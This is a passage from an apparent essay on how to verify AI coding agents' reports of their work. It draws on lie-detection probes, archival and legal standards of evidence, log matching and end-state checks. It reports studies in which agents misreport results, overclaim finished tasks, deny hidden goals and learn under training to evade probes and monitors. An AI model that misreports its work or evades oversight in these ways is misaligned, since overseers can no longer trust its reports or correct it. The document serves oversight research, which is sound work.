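These figures come from only 37 runs with false claims. The false-alarm rates are per turn, and runs averaged 16 turns, so the share of honest runs with at least one false alarm may be higher. If the 2% rate held for whole reports, an alarm would multiply the odds that a report was false by about 28, while the absence of an alarm would cut those odds by only a little more than half.

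Zhang and colleagues ran this probe on the activations of another model, GLM-4.7-Flash, as it processed the transcripts, rather than on Gemini's own activations. The probe is therefore closer to a judge model reading the transcript than to a measurement of the agent. It cannot detect information in Gemini's activations that Gemini did not write down.

In *Telling FIBS* (2026), Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues at the research organisation FAR.AI measured the activations of the models they were testing. They collected 163,016 transcripts labelled by whether the model had said something it believed to be false, and trained probes on 152,980 of them. They then instructed agents to carry out a hidden task alongside the user's. After each tool call, they added a question such as "Did you do anything the user did not ask you to do?" and compared the probe's scores for the answers "Yes" and "No".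 The best probe reached an AUROC of 0.987, while the best monitor that read only the agent's actions reached 0.977.

Another of their tests shows that activations can contain information that the text does not. Two versions of a model both denied having a particular hidden goal, but only one had been trained to pursue it. Although the transcripts had the same structure, a probe detected 94% of the false denials with a 3% false alarm rate. A simpler method may do about as well. It compares how likely a model is to answer "Yes" or "No" when asked if it had been truthful. Across eight models with hidden goals, this method had a median AUROC of 0.913, against 0.908 for the probe.

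These results improve on those of Cooney and colleagues from a few months earlier. Their two probes had balanced accuracies of 0.85 and 0.81 on models instructed to lie, but only 0.52 and 0.65 on models trained to lie. Balanced accuracy is the average of accuracy on lies and on truths, so guessing scores 0.5. Hollinsworth and colleagues used seven of the same trained models, and attribute their improvement to more varied training data and probes that combine many layers and words.

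Their probes still failed in some situations. One model promoted a fictional cloud company to business customers but not to users on the free plan. When free users asked if it had this goal, it said no, and the probe flagged only 2% of these denials. The researchers suggest that the model may not have "believed" it had the goal in that setting. Such a probe can only be as accurate as the model's beliefs, so it would not flag a false report from an agent that believed its tests had passed.

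### The shortage of labelled lies

A probe learns whatever distinguishes its training examples, which may not be deception. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (Jayabahu, 2026) demonstrates this with a game in which a model tells allies truthfully whether a secret number is 0 or 1 and tells rivals the opposite. With allies, the true answer is always the expected answer, so a probe trained only on those conversations cannot distinguish the two. One such probe scored an AUROC of 0.006 on conversations with rivals, ranking the answers almost perfectly backwards. A probe trained on both kinds of conversation scored 1.000.

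A probe trained only on honest reports of finished work could have the same flaw, because the truth and the expected report always match in its training examples. To avoid this, the training data needs examples of false reports, probably of several kinds. In *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026) improved AUROC by only 0.032 with a single general probe, but estimated that matching probes to types of deception could raise it by 0.108.

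Trustworthy examples are scarce. In *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) give three reasons why an apparent lie may not involve deliberate deception:

- **Reflex.** A model trained to give wrong answers to anyone named Alice may simply be responding to the name, as an opossum plays dead when threatened.
- **Role-play.** A model told to act as a dishonest character may treat the conversation as fiction.
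- **Changed belief.** A prompt may alter what the model takes to be true, so that its false answer is sincere.

Cooney and colleagues tried to verify a model's beliefs by looking for their effects in other tasks. They trained a model to believe that its user was a woman and to deny knowing the user's gender. When asked for a French translation of a sentence about going to a bakery, the model used the feminine form *allée*. But researchers can prove that a model holds a hidden belief only if they already have some way of detecting it, so such tests leave out the lies that are hardest to detect.

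Overclaims are easier to label in one respect, because a log can prove that there was no second test run. But the log does not show whether the agent registered this when it wrote the report, which is what the probe is supposed to detect.

### Traces that the author did not mean to leave

Activations are the most promising of the three sources for catching an agent that hides what it knows, because a model does not produce them for anyone to read. In this respect they resemble the cracks in Mark Hofmann's ink. But those cracks were traces of how he had made the document, while researchers use probes to look for traces of what the model believed as it wrote. Researchers also infer the link between activations and lying from examples. They have no equivalent of the chemistry that explains why artificially aged ink cracks. Most customers of commercial models cannot make the measurement because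 they lack access to the model's internals.

### How training can destroy a signal

If developers train a model against a signal that reveals misbehaviour, the model can learn to suppress the signal and keep misbehaving. When researchers in OpenAI's 2025 experiments penalised a model for reasoning about cheating, it cheated less often, but the monitor missed almost all the cheating that remained. OpenAI therefore advised developers not to put strong training pressure on a model's reasoning.

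Cundy and Gleave (2025), in *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion*, studied the same problem with a probe. They gave an undetected lie 2 points, the truth 1 and a detected lie −1. If the probe catches a fraction t of lies, a lie scores 2 − 3t on average, so lying at random scores higher than telling the truth only when the probe catches fewer than a third of lies. But a model that explores many answers can find the kinds of lie the probe misses, and some models ended up deceptive in more than 85% of their answers.

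This did not always happen. Models became honest when the probe caught enough lies or when a strong penalty kept them close to the original model. Training on existing answers, without exploring new ones, kept deception below 25% at realistic detection rates. Using a detector in training is therefore risky, but it can still make models honest.

Confessions could lose their value in the same way. They work because the model isn't penalised for admitting a failure. If a developer used confessions to penalise the main answer, the model would again have an incentive to hide its failures.

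Developers have also put this kind of pressure on reasoning by accident. In 2026, OpenAI disclosed that graders had seen some models' reasoning during training. Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* notes that Anthropic had made the same mistake in 8% of training episodes for Claude Mythos, Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. OpenAI found that its measure of how well monitors could use the reasoning stayed fairly steady. The reviewer agreed that serious damage was unlikely, but said this measure could miss a model that stopped mentioning something rare, such as a harmful goal.

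Keeping graders from seeing a model's reasoning may not be enough, because training on its answers can also change how it reasons. A customer cannot tell from reading an agent's reasoning whether training has changed it, and has to rely on what the developer discloses about the training.

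## How do archives and courts establish where a record came from?

Reasoning, confessions and probes all depend on the model that wrote the report. Archivists and courts often start instead with a record's provenance, which they can investigate even when the contents look perfect.

### Deeds cut in two

In the Middle Ages, people often recorded an agreement in a chirograph. A scribe wrote the text twice on one sheet of parchment, put a word such as *chirographum* in the gap between the copies, and cut through the word, often along a wavy or toothed line. Each party kept one piece. If they later disagreed, they could put the pieces together and see whether the edges and the cut letters matched, which took no knowledge of old handwriting or Latin style.

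Suppose a landlord and a tenant agree on a rent of ten shillings, and the tenant scrapes the figure off his copy of the deed and writes five. The landlord's copy still shows ten. To forge a whole deed, the tenant would need the landlord to hold a matching piece, so even a skilled forger would need help from the person who would lose by the forgery.

Two parties can still collude against a third, such as an heir or a creditor. From 1195, clerks in the English royal courts wrote three copies of each land settlement and kept the third, so the parties could not secretly change the terms later. A chirograph also proves only that both sides accepted the wording, so its pieces will fit together even if it gives the size of a 15-acre field as 20 acres.

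### Letters copied into registers

Chanceries, the writing offices of kings and popes, kept registers for a similar purpose. Clerks copied outgoing letters into books or onto rolls that stayed in the office. Long series of these registers survive from 1198 for the popes and 1199 for the English kings. If a monastery presented a royal letter granting it a market, officials could look for the grant on the roll for that year. A monk who forged the letter would also have needed an entry on the king's roll, which usually meant corrupting a clerk.

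A seal gave weaker protection because a thief could reuse it. Pope Gregory VII once left the usual lead seal off a letter because he feared that enemies would capture the seal and use it for forgeries.

The more complete a register is, the more strongly a missing entry suggests forgery. Suppose clerks registered one genuine letter in five and no forgeries. A missing entry then multiplies the odds that a letter is genuine by 0.8. If they registered 99 in 100 genuine letters, it multiplies the odds by 0.01. A harness normally logs every tool call, so the missing second test run in the leap-year example is strong evidence against the agent.

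Registers could also contain accurate copies of forgeries. The owner of an old charter could ask the king to confirm it, and the chancery would copy its text into a new letter and onto the roll. If the old charter was forged, the entry still proved that the king had confirmed it, but not that his ancestor had granted it.

### Unbroken custody

Hilary Jenkinson, an archivist at the Public Record Office in London, made custody central to archival theory in *A Manual of Archive Administration* (1922). He defined archives as documents that people drew up or used in the course of some business, and that they or their legitimate successors kept for their own reference. He thought such documents were impartial, because their writers were not trying to inform historians, and authentic, because an unbroken line of responsible custodians had left outsiders little chance to tamper with them.

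Jenkinson's case for impartiality is the weaker of the two. A merchant who understates his cargo to a customs officer is not writing for historians, but he still has a good reason to lie. An agent's final report has a similar problem, because the agent writes it for the person who will judge the work. The harness, however, logs a tool call whether or not the result makes the agent look good.

His case for authenticity assumes that custodians control what goes into an archive as well as what comes out. John Drewe, a British fraudster, showed that this assumption can be false.

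### The Drewe case

In 1986 Drewe saw an advertisement by the painter John Myatt offering "genuine fakes" for £150. He commissioned paintings in the styles of well-known modern artists and invented a history for them. The Art Newspaper describes how he got into the archive of the Tate Gallery in London and put photographs of the fakes among the records of two real galleries, the Hanover and the O'Hana. He also tampered with the archives of the Institute of Contemporary Arts.

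At the National Art Library, part of London's Victoria and Albert Museum (V&A), he replaced historic exhibition catalogues with forgeries that listed his paintings. The V&A's *From Artifice to Artefact* shows one of the forged catalogues, which lists three works attributed to Alberto Giacometti.

Buyers who checked a painting's history could now find it in the files of a respected institution. When the auction house Phillips sold a supposed Ben Nicholson gouache in 1993, its entry for the work cited the Tate's records, according to The Art Newspaper. One expert told The Independent that he had accepted some Nicholsons in good faith before realising that something was wrong. Provenance that seemed strong had led experts to discount what they saw. If a picture looked slightly off, he said, they sometimes assumed the artist had had a bad day.

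Some invented figures show how much weaker the archive's records became as evidence. Suppose that 40% of genuine paintings appear in a gallery's old records, and only one fake in a thousand does. An entry is then 400 times as likely for a genuine painting as for a fake, which is a likelihood ratio of 400. If a forger adds an entry for every fake, the ratio falls to 0.4, and a painting with an entry is more likely to be fake than one without.

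The Tate had custody of the Hanover records throughout, but Drewe needed only a reader's access. His £20,000 donation to the gallery probably helped his standing there. The Art Newspaper (1998) reported that the archivist Jennifer Booth conceded at his trial that someone might have taken a page while staff were briefly out of the room and brought it back on another visit. She also said that a former director had once removed papers and later returned them, which access rules for the public would not have prevented.

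The tampering also left evidence. The Independent reported that a dealer discovered one forgery by checking its history at the Tate, and the V&A says the forged catalogues played a vital part in Drewe's downfall. Replacing a printed catalogue is risky because other copies may survive in libraries the forger has never visited. A court convicted both men of conspiracy to defraud in February 1999.

Anyone who relies on an archive needs to know who owns the building and who can add or replace papers in it. Anyone checking an agent's report likewise needs to know which files the agent can write to. If it can edit the folder that holds the test results, those results deserve little more trust than its report.

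### Authentic records that are false

Luciana Duranti, an archival scholar who began applying diplomatics to modern records in the 1980s, distinguished reliability from authenticity, which people often confuse. A record is reliable if it can stand for the facts it describes, which depends on how its maker produced it. It is authentic if it is what it purports to be and nobody has altered or replaced it, which depends on how people have passed it on and kept it.

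Suppose a nurse has to measure a patient's temperature every four hours. One night she misses the 2 a.m. round, and at six she writes in a normal reading for it. The chart is authentic, because she wrote it on the hospital's form and the hospital has kept it safe ever since. But the 2 a.m. entry is false, and tracing the chart's custody won't reveal that.

| | Reliability | Authenticity |
|---|---|---|
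| What it depends on | Who made the record, and how closely a procedure controlled them | How people sent, copied and stored it |
| How the temperature chart could fail | The nurse invents a reading | Someone swaps the page a year later |
| How the record of an agent's run could fail | The agent reports a test run that never happened | Someone edits the log after the run |
| What would help | A thermometer that writes to the chart itself | A copy in someone else's keeping |

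Neither better storage nor a cryptographic signature can make a false record true. A signature can only show who signed a report and that the report has not changed since.

### Chain of custody and business records

Courts also have to decide whether a jury may see a record. US federal courts have unusually detailed rules for records made by machines, so they are a useful test case.

For physical evidence, lawyers rely on a chain of custody. A police officer who seizes a bag of powder seals it, labels it and signs for it, and so does everyone who handles it afterwards. The prosecution can then show that the laboratory tested the powder that the officer seized. Courts usually still admit evidence with a gap in its chain, though the jury may trust it less.

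The general standard for authenticity is low. Under Rule 901(a) of the Federal Rules of Evidence, a party needs only enough evidence for a jury to find that an item is what the party says it is.

An authentic record may still be hearsay, meaning a statement that someone made outside the trial and that a party offers as proof of what it asserts. Courts generally exclude hearsay because the other side cannot cross-examine the person who made the statement. Rule 803(6) makes an exception for business records if:

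1. someone with knowledge made the record, or supplied the information, at or near the time of the event;
2. the business kept it in the course of a regular activity;
3. making such records was a regular practice of that activity;
4. a custodian or other qualified person confirms all this, in court or in a written certificate.

The opponent can still keep the record out by showing that its source, or the way someone prepared it, makes it untrustworthy.

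The committee that drafted the exception reasoned that businesses check their records systematically and act on them, that regular recording builds habits of precision, and that employees have a duty to be accurate. A warehouse that keeps a careless stock ledger, for example, soon sends out the wrong goods, and customers complain.

These reasons no longer apply when a record serves mainly to defend its author. In *Palmer v. Hoffman* (1943), a railway wanted to use a statement that a train's engineer, who had since died, had given two days after a crossing accident. The railway routinely took such statements, but the Supreme Court refused to treat this one as a business record because it was useful mainly for lawsuits, not for running trains.

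### Records made by machines

The hearsay rule covers statements by people, so federal courts have generally held that it does not apply to output a machine produces automatically. In 2015 the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, considered a Google Earth image with a marker near the Mexican border, where agents had arrested a man. The court reasoned that the marker was not hearsay if the program had placed and labelled it from coordinates, but would have been if a person had typed the label.

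Three rules deal with showing where such output came from.

| Rule | What it covers | What the party must provide | What the opponent can still dispute |
|---|---|---|---|
| 901(b)(9) | The result of a process or system | Evidence that describes the process and shows that it "produces an accurate result" | Whether this particular result is right |
| 902(13) | A record generated by an electronic process | A certificate from a qualified person, in place of a live witness | Whether the information is reliable |
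| 902(14) | Data copied from a device or file | A certificate that the copy matches, usually because both give the same hash, a code computed from their contents | Whether someone altered the original before the copying |

Rule 901(b)(9) makes accuracy a condition of authenticity, although Duranti treated the two as separate qualities. *On the Potential Abrogation of Federal Rule of Evidence 901(b)(9)*, an essay in the Texas Law Review, gives examples of this confusion. In one, a federal court in Mississippi held that movement data from a UPS truck was not self-authenticating because the certificates did not address the system's accuracy. But even if the truck's location sensor had been wrong by a mile, the data would still have been UPS's genuine record.

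The essay's search for court opinions on this rule between January 2020 and April 2026 found only 19. The party offering the evidence had relied on the rule in just two of them. Thirteen mentioned a simpler route, testimony from a witness who knows what the item is.

### Proposed rules for AI evidence

None of these rules was written with AI in mind, and one gap worried the committee that drafts changes to them. If an expert witness uses an AI system, Rule 702 requires the expert's methods to be reliable. If a party submits the system's output directly, or through someone who only ran the system, Rule 702 may not apply. Jesse Furman, the judge who chairs the committee, adds in *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules* (2026) that a certificate under Rule 902(13) does not fill the gap, because it establishes authenticity, not reliability.

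Proposed Rule 707 would apply the expert standard to such output. The committee voted 8–1 in May 2025 to publish a draft, with the Justice Department dissenting, according to Proskauer's *Machine Generated Evidence Challenges the Federal Rules*. Some commenters saw no problem yet that needed a rule. Others feared the rule would encourage parties to use AI evidence without a human expert. According to Law360's *Key Details To Know As Judiciary Rules Face Decisive Votes*, Andrea Roth, a law professor at Berkeley, replied that the existing rules already allow this.

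In May 2026 the committee rewrote the draft so that a party would ordinarily need an expert to explain how the system works. In exceptional cases, other proof, such as convincing validation tests, would be enough. Under the draft note, judges would also consider what records a system keeps, what it deletes and whether anyone can audit its output. But the committee held the new version back for further study, and it would need another round of public comment, so it could not take effect before December 2029. Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* reported that by early November 2026 officials were "inching toward mothballing" the whole AI project.

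A separate working draft, Rule 901(c), deals with deepfakes. Anyone who alleged that an item was an AI fabrication would first have to produce evidence. The other side would then have to prove that the item was more likely than not authentic. According to the draft note, a witness who recognises a recording will not usually be enough, since a good fake can fool the witness too. The committee has not proposed this rule either, partly because only 15 judges in a survey of the federal courts had dealt with the issue.

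In *Proof Is Becoming a Subscription*, Brinsa (2026) puts the number of judges who replied at 931 and points out that the survey could not count fakes that nobody challenged. He also describes eight facts that the committee's reporter proposed could support an allegation of fabrication, including inconsistent timestamps, a missing original file and gaps in the chain of custody. By Brinsa's count, at most two of the eight concern something a person could see or hear in the item itself.

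### Would an agent's report count as a business record?

A US court might never reach this question. Furman's committee thinks the hearsay rule probably does not apply to AI output, because nobody can cross-examine an AI system. Output that is not hearsay needs no exception. The reasons for the exception are still a good test of whether to trust a report.

A company could make a reasonable case for trusting its agent's reports. The agent writes one at the end of every run, within seconds of the work, usually with the results of its tool calls still in its context. The company stores the reports and acts on them, for example by releasing the code. If the agent resembles those in Advani's customer-service study, where up to 93% of claims of success were true, the company could add that experience supports its trust.

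The opponent would answer that these facts meet the rule's wording but not its purpose. Regular practice makes a clerk accurate because colleagues find the mistakes and the clerk has to answer for them. If people at the company read the agent's report without checking it, nobody finds its mistakes. In OverclaimBench, at most 47% of claims to have completed a review were true, which is the kind of evidence that shows a source is untrustworthy. The report also resembles the engineer's statement in *Palmer v. Hoffman*, because its author is describing its own performance to the people who will judge it.

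The opponent has the better argument, at least where nobody routinely compares the reports with anything else. A company that did compare them and corrected the errors would come closer to the systematic checking that the exception assumes. It would not help for an employee to paste the report into the company's records, because the employee doesn't know what happened in the run.

Proposed Rule 707 would probably not cover the claim that all 48 tests passed, since an ordinary witness could testify to that. It might cover a claim that the new code is secure, which is more like an expert's opinion.

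The case for admitting the harness's log is much stronger. Software writes each entry when the call happens, in the same way for every run, and developers use the log to find faults. No person asserts anything in an automatic entry, so the hearsay rule is unlikely to apply. An engineer who knows the harness could certify the log under Rule 902(13), and matching hashes could show under Rule 902(14) that the copy in court is exact.

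An opponent could still reasonably object that the agent chose the commands and could have set what they printed, much as a person might type a label onto a map, so a logged "48 passed" may be the agent's own words. The engineer would also have to know whether the harness drops failed calls or truncates long results.

If the company that sells the agent also holds the only copy of the log, it could change the log without the customer knowing, like a landlord who kept both halves of a chirograph. If the customer received each entry during the run, they could at least detect later changes.

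## How is a report compared with the log and with the state of the world?

Agents and intruders can sometimes alter logs, but suppose the developer in the leap-year example has a copy of the action log and good reason to trust it. The developer can then check each claim in the report against the log, however well the report reads.

### Matching claims to log entries

The comparison has four steps:

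1. Split the report into single claims.
2. Sort the claims. An action claim says that the agent did something, an outcome claim says how things now stand, and a non-action claim says that the agent left something alone.
3. Look in the log for the entries that bear on each claim. An action claim needs the call that carried it out. An outcome claim needs a call that tested the outcome. A non-action claim needs a search of the whole log for any call that contradicts it.
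4. Mark the claims that the log contradicts or does not support.

Suppose that the leap-year report also said that the agent had changed no other file.

| Claim | Kind | What would support it | What the log contains | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| I corrected the rule in the date file | Action | An edit to that file | Two edits | Supported |
| I ran the tests again after the last edit | Action | A test run after the second edit | One test run, before the second edit | Contradicted |
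| All 48 tests pass | Outcome | 48 passes from a run after the second edit | 46 passes and 2 failures from the earlier run | Unsupported |
| I changed no other file | Non-action | No call that changes another file | No such call | Supported |

The claim that all 48 tests pass is unsupported but not contradicted, because the second edit may have fixed both failures. The claim about other files is the most fragile, because it could be false if the log is missing even one entry.

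A checker has to consider the order of the calls in the log as well as their content. One that looked for a test run anywhere in the log would find one and accept the false claim. *Can Terminal Agents Trust Their Own Verification?* (2026) is stricter and counts a call as verification only if it comes after the work exists and gathers outside evidence about a requirement of the task. Running the program on an input counts, as does searching a finished file for an expected line. Exploring the files beforehand doesn't count, nor does a remark that the result looks correct.

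Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich give a real example in which an agent reported, "All tests pass." Its log contained twelve actions, all of them file reads or commands, and every command was a text search through the test files. A text search can show that a test exists, but not whether it passes. This outcome claim is unsupported because the log contains no test run. The agent may still have believed the claim, and the tests may even have passed. In other reports from the same collection, the agent claimed to have sent its changes to a shared repository or opened a request to merge them, but the log contained no such command.

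Agents also test one version of their work and deliver another. In *AgentSWE* (2026), a benchmark in which coding agents build other agents, GPT-5.6 Sol reported that its finished program produced the required output in both development cases, but the file it delivered differed from every version it had run. The same comparison of reports with records found nine unsupported reports, and in all nine the agent claimed to have completed the task. The records contradicted none of the 21 reports in which the agent admitted partial completion or failure.

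### What 5,851 coding sessions contained

Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich matched reports to logs in 5,851 sessions from SWE-chat, a public collection of recordings of developers using coding agents in their own projects. The sessions include 355,942 tool calls, and about 83% of the sessions used Claude Code.

A language model extracted 20,641 claims from the agents' reports. Of these, 62.7% were about actions, 32.0% about outcomes and 5.3% about non-actions. Simple rules matched claims that named a file or command, and a judge model handled just over half of the claims. The researchers then calculated how much each report left out:

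omission = 1 − (log entries that some claim refers to / all log entries)

Omission averaged 0.906, meaning that reports covered about one action in eleven (9%), the figure given earlier. High omission was unavoidable because a typical session had 59 actions and a typical report made only four claims. Reports were only 1.6 percentage points less complete when the developer later changed or removed the agent's code, so an incomplete report was only a weak sign that the work was bad.

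The researchers also gave a model the report alone and asked it to list the kinds of action the agent had taken, such as reading, writing or running commands. They scored each list against the log from 0 (nothing in common) to 1 (a perfect match). The average was 0.20, even though the model did not have to name specific files or commands.

They wrote the plan, the log and the report as sequences of these kinds of action to test whether reports drift towards the agent's plan. The longest common subsequence (LCS) of two sequences is the longest series of steps that appears in both in the same order, even if other steps come in between.

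divergence = 1 − LCS(plan, log) / length of plan

drift = [LCS(report, plan) − LCS(report, log)] / length of report

Divergence is 0 when the agent carried out its whole plan in order. Drift, which the researchers call "repair", is positive when the report fits the plan better than it fits the log.

Agents abandoned an average of 27.7% of their planned steps. This seems harmless in itself, since sessions with more divergence were no more likely to need a developer's corrections. Across the 2,327 sessions with all three records, the median drift was exactly 0. But the further an agent departed from its plan, the more its report drifted towards the plan, with a correlation of 0.55. On the fitted line, drift was 0.77 higher for an agent that followed none of its plan than for one that followed all of it. Allowing for the lengths of the three sequences barely changed this.

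This measure cannot show that a particular report is false. In the leap-year example, the plan was to read, write and run, but the log contains a second write after the run. The report mentions a correction and a test run, which fits both sequences, so its drift is 0 even though one of its claims is false.

### Why the judge model failed

Before relying on the judge model, Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich checked its verdicts on 99 claims. A person read each claim and its log without seeing the judge's verdict and decided whether any logged action supported it.

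| | Judge: supported | Judge: unsupported |
|---|---|---|
| Person: supported | 29 | 7 |
| Person: unsupported | 37 | 26 |

They agreed on 55 claims, or 55.6%. Some of that agreement would happen by chance. The judge accepted 66 claims and the person 36, so two raters who gave verdicts at random in those proportions would still agree 45.5% of the time. Cohen's kappa measures how far agreement exceeds chance, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement:

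kappa = (0.556 − 0.455) / (1 − 0.455) = 0.185

By the usual standards, such a figure is too low to rely on. Most of the errors also favoured the agent. The person found support for only 29 of the 66 claims that the judge accepted. The judge was right more often when it rejected a claim, as the person agreed with 26 of its 33 rejections.

The researchers therefore conclude only that the true share of unsupported claims is probably higher than the 35.3% the judge found. Their omission figure is safer, because a lenient judge can only err by matching too many actions to the report, which would undercount omissions.

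They did not test why the judge was lenient. One likely reason is that a long log nearly always contains something related to a claim. A judge that looks for a related entry will accept text searches in test files as support for "All tests pass", while a careful reader looks for an entry that shows whether the tests passed.

Advani found a similar weakness in judge models that saw only the sequence of an agent's calls to its apps. The judges tended to treat longer sequences as signs of success, even if no call had changed anything. Warning GPT-4o that read-only calls cannot complete a task that requires a change raised its AUROC from 0.39 to only 0.54. A simple program trained on the same kind of sequences scored 0.95 at telling false claims of success from admitted failures. For example, it had learned that agents making false claims often read the same data repeatedly and then stopped.

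A newer judge, GPT-6 Astra, has done much better on reports from SWE-chat. In *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, Yang, He and colleagues (2026) annotated 435 reports and found at least one false or unsupported claim in 162 of them (37.2%). They then gave GPT-6 Astra the reports and the records of the work that preceded them. When they simply asked it to find unfaithful claims, it caught 60% of them, and 79% of its flags were correct. When they added detailed instructions based on common kinds of misreporting, it caught 87%, and 91% of its flags were correct. With those instructions, a flag multiplied the odds that a claim was unfaithful by about 39, and the absence of a flag divided them by about 7.5.

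These results make it reasonable to use a model for the first check of a log. The newer study used both a stronger model and better instructions, so the results do not show which change mattered more. The researchers also warn that their annotations may share some of the detector's errors. The detector can also be too strict. It rejected a claim that an installation command had created a certain file, because the agent had not checked for the file afterwards, although that command normally creates it.

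### Real entries that do not support the claim

Wholly invented actions seem to be a small part of the problem. Yang, He and colleagues also analysed 339 claims from cases where a user challenged a report and the agent admitted the mistake. Only 13 misstated whether or when an action happened or what it changed. In 235 (69.3%), the agent overstated what its work achieved, often after real edits and successful tests.

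| What the agent reported | What the log contained | Why it was not enough |
|---|---|---|
| An update to a proposed code change was "Done" | 225 passing tests and a successful upload | The upload went to a different repository from the one the proposal used |
| The live service was "deployed and healthy" | A successful health check | The check named an older version of the code |
| A code checker's result was "All clean" | A line saying that it had checked 236 files | The agent had filtered out the lines that would have listed errors |
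| A plug-in should "start normally" | A successful start-up test lasting 19 milliseconds | The test used a stand-in for the real program, and the plug-in hung when the user tried it |

A log entry matches a claim only if it records the same type of action on the same object and version, under the same conditions, and its result is complete enough to show any failure. Checking this is slow for a person reading a log of hundreds of calls.

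*LEDGER* (Kim, Miao and Liu, 2026) describes a tool that maps these connections. It runs beside the agent, copies the session's transcript and divides it into records of messages, calls and results. It then groups the records into pieces of work and phases, and links them with labels such as "produces", "checked by" and "supports". A reviewer can start from a claim in the final report and follow the links back to the file, test or command behind it.

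In one of their two examples, an agent added a function to NetworkX, a library for analysing networks, and the function passed its tests. The agent then looked up how similar functions handled missing points in a network, added a safeguard and a new test, and ran the tests again. The final report mentioned one successful run. The map showed which run had tested the main function and which had tested the safeguard.

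Ordinary software copies the records, but a language model decides how to group and link them, so a "supports" link may be wrong in the same way as a lenient judge's verdict. Kim and colleagues call the map an aid to review and keep the original records one click away. Their two examples show how a reviewer could use the map, but not how often its links are wrong or whether it helps reviewers catch more false claims.

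### Ten claimed fixes

A developer can also compare a report with the work itself. Lei and Lei did this in *PASS Is a Claim, Not an Observation* (2026), using a platform where a coordinating agent announces repairs to other agents. In 179 announcements, they found ten claims that a specific repair had been made to a specific file, and they tested each claim in three ways.

| Test | Claims that passed |
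|---|---|
| The file's last modification was no earlier than the announcement | 7 of 10 |
| The protective code was in the named file | 6 of 10 |
| The announcement gave enough detail for someone else to find the repair | 8 of 10 |

The main result is that four of the ten fixes were not where the agent said they were. This is a good reason to look, but it does not mean that four fixes were missing. In two cases, the code was in another file. In a third, it was in a file with the right name but in a folder that the search did not cover. In the fourth, Lei and Lei later found the expected text in the files they had searched and could not reproduce their own verdict.

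The test of modification times also seems backwards, because an agent would normally change a file before announcing the change. A file may pass only because it was edited again later. None of the tests ran the code, so even the six confirmed fixes might not work. Lei and Lei operate the platform and its coordinating agent, so the study is not an outside audit. As they partly acknowledge, the case supports their title, because a checker's verdict is also a claim, and someone should be able to repeat the check behind it.

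### Checking the end state

A log can be accurate even when the result is wrong. *Cleaning an Agent's History Hurts When the World Still Holds the Error* (Pakhomov, Pang and colleagues, 2026) examined 1,350 runs in which agents filled in plans, such as a week of meals. The agents declared 1,074 of the plans finished, but 393 of those contained a wrong value that the agent had chosen and a tool had correctly confirmed as set.

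An end-state check looks for such errors in the result. In one small experiment, an independent tester gave two language models, Mistral Small and gpt-oss-120b, control of a web browser. Each model attempted each of four simple tasks 20 times, for 160 runs in total. Before each run, the tester set a success condition and did not show it to the agent. For a login task, the final page had to show a "Logout" link. When the agent stopped, a program inspected the page and compared it with the agent's claim.

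The agents succeeded in 64 runs, failed but reported success in 91, and ran out of steps without reporting anything in 5. No agent reported failure. A claim of success was therefore true in 64 of 155 cases (41%), and it was only about 1.05 times as likely after a success as after a failure (the likelihood ratio). Nobody could have told the successful runs from the failed ones by reading the reports, but the program did so by checking the page.

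In the login task, an older model, Llama 3.3 70B, logged in and correctly noted that the "Logout" link proved its success, but then clicked the link. Now logged out, it reported that the "Login" link showed a successful login. It failed in a similar way in 34 of 89 runs.

The experiment used small models on simple pages, and one person designed, ran and checked everything. The agents could also recognise an obvious failure. When the tester deliberately broke the login session halfway through, Mistral Small reported failure in 18 of 20 runs. The experiment still shows clearly how to check an end state, because the tester chose the condition in advance, kept it from the agent and checked it without relying on the agent's account.

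The condition also has to cover more than the requested result. *Task-State Governance* (2026) requires evidence that the agent made the intended change and that protected items stayed the same. Otherwise, an agent could do nothing and take credit for a result that already existed, or it could repair the date function but break the payment page and still pass the check.

The result of a check also depends on where the checker looks. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) warns that a web page can look right even though the agent has modified the wrong account. The verifier in *VeriCUA* (2026) therefore reads data on the machine after the agent has finished. In one case, the agent recorded three clips when the user had asked for one video. Two other judges passed the run, but the verifier found the extra clips in the media store. In another case, the judges failed a run, but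 the playback database showed that the agent had queued the right items in the right order.

If the system's final state is no longer available, a checker can sometimes rebuild it from the log. *Evaluating Open-Weight E-Commerce Agents with Environment-Grounded Verification* (2026) reconstructs a customer's shopping cart by applying each successful tool result in order. Any change missing from the log will also be missing from the rebuilt cart. The paper uses a judge model only for questions that can't be answered from the records, such as how good the agent's messages to the customer were.

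### When the final state misleads

Two runs can end in the same state after very different events. *Characterizing LLM Agent Behaviors in Module Shadowing Environments* (Yang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) showed this with a security problem in the programming language Python. Python programs load modules, which are ready-made pieces of code. Python may search the working folder first, so if someone has left a file there with the same name as a standard module, Python runs that file instead. The planted file can then load the real module, and the program carries on as usual.

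The researchers put such a file in the working folder and gave agents a routine data-processing task. The planted code was harmless and only wrote a marker file each time it ran. Fifteen models each attempted the task six times. A monitor outside the agent's environment recorded whenever anything created, changed, renamed or deleted a file.

The planted code ran in 62 of the 90 attempts. An inspector who looked only at the marker's location afterwards would have found the following:

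| At the marker's location after the run | Planted code ran | Planted code did not run |
|---|---|---|
| The original marker | 52 | 0 |
| Nothing | 6 | 27 |
| Something else, written by the agent | 4 | 1 |

In six attempts the agent had deleted the marker, which left the folder looking as if nothing had happened. In four others it had overwritten the marker, once with a summary of its task. In one attempt the agent had avoided the planted code but happened to save its own report in the same place. The file history distinguished these cases because it kept the earlier events and the agent could not alter it.

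Only 13 of the 62 final reports mentioned the problem, although agents had shown some awareness of the risk in 46 of the transcripts. Three of the 13 said that the code had not run, but in one of those cases the monitor had recorded 19 executions.

Deleting a stray file can be routine cleanup, so the missing markers don't show that the agents meant to hide anything. A file history shows that a marker appeared but not what caused it, so the researchers counted the planted code as having run only when the monitor and the agent's commands agreed.

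### Tests and proofs that ignore the story

Some checks use neither the report nor the log. For example, a developer can run the date function on dates for which they already know the correct output, and the result doesn't depend on who wrote the function or what they said about it.

Such tests are stronger if the agent has not seen them. An agent with access to the tests can write code that handles only those dates, or can change the tests. A hidden test is one that the developer keeps out of the agent's reach and runs only on the finished work.

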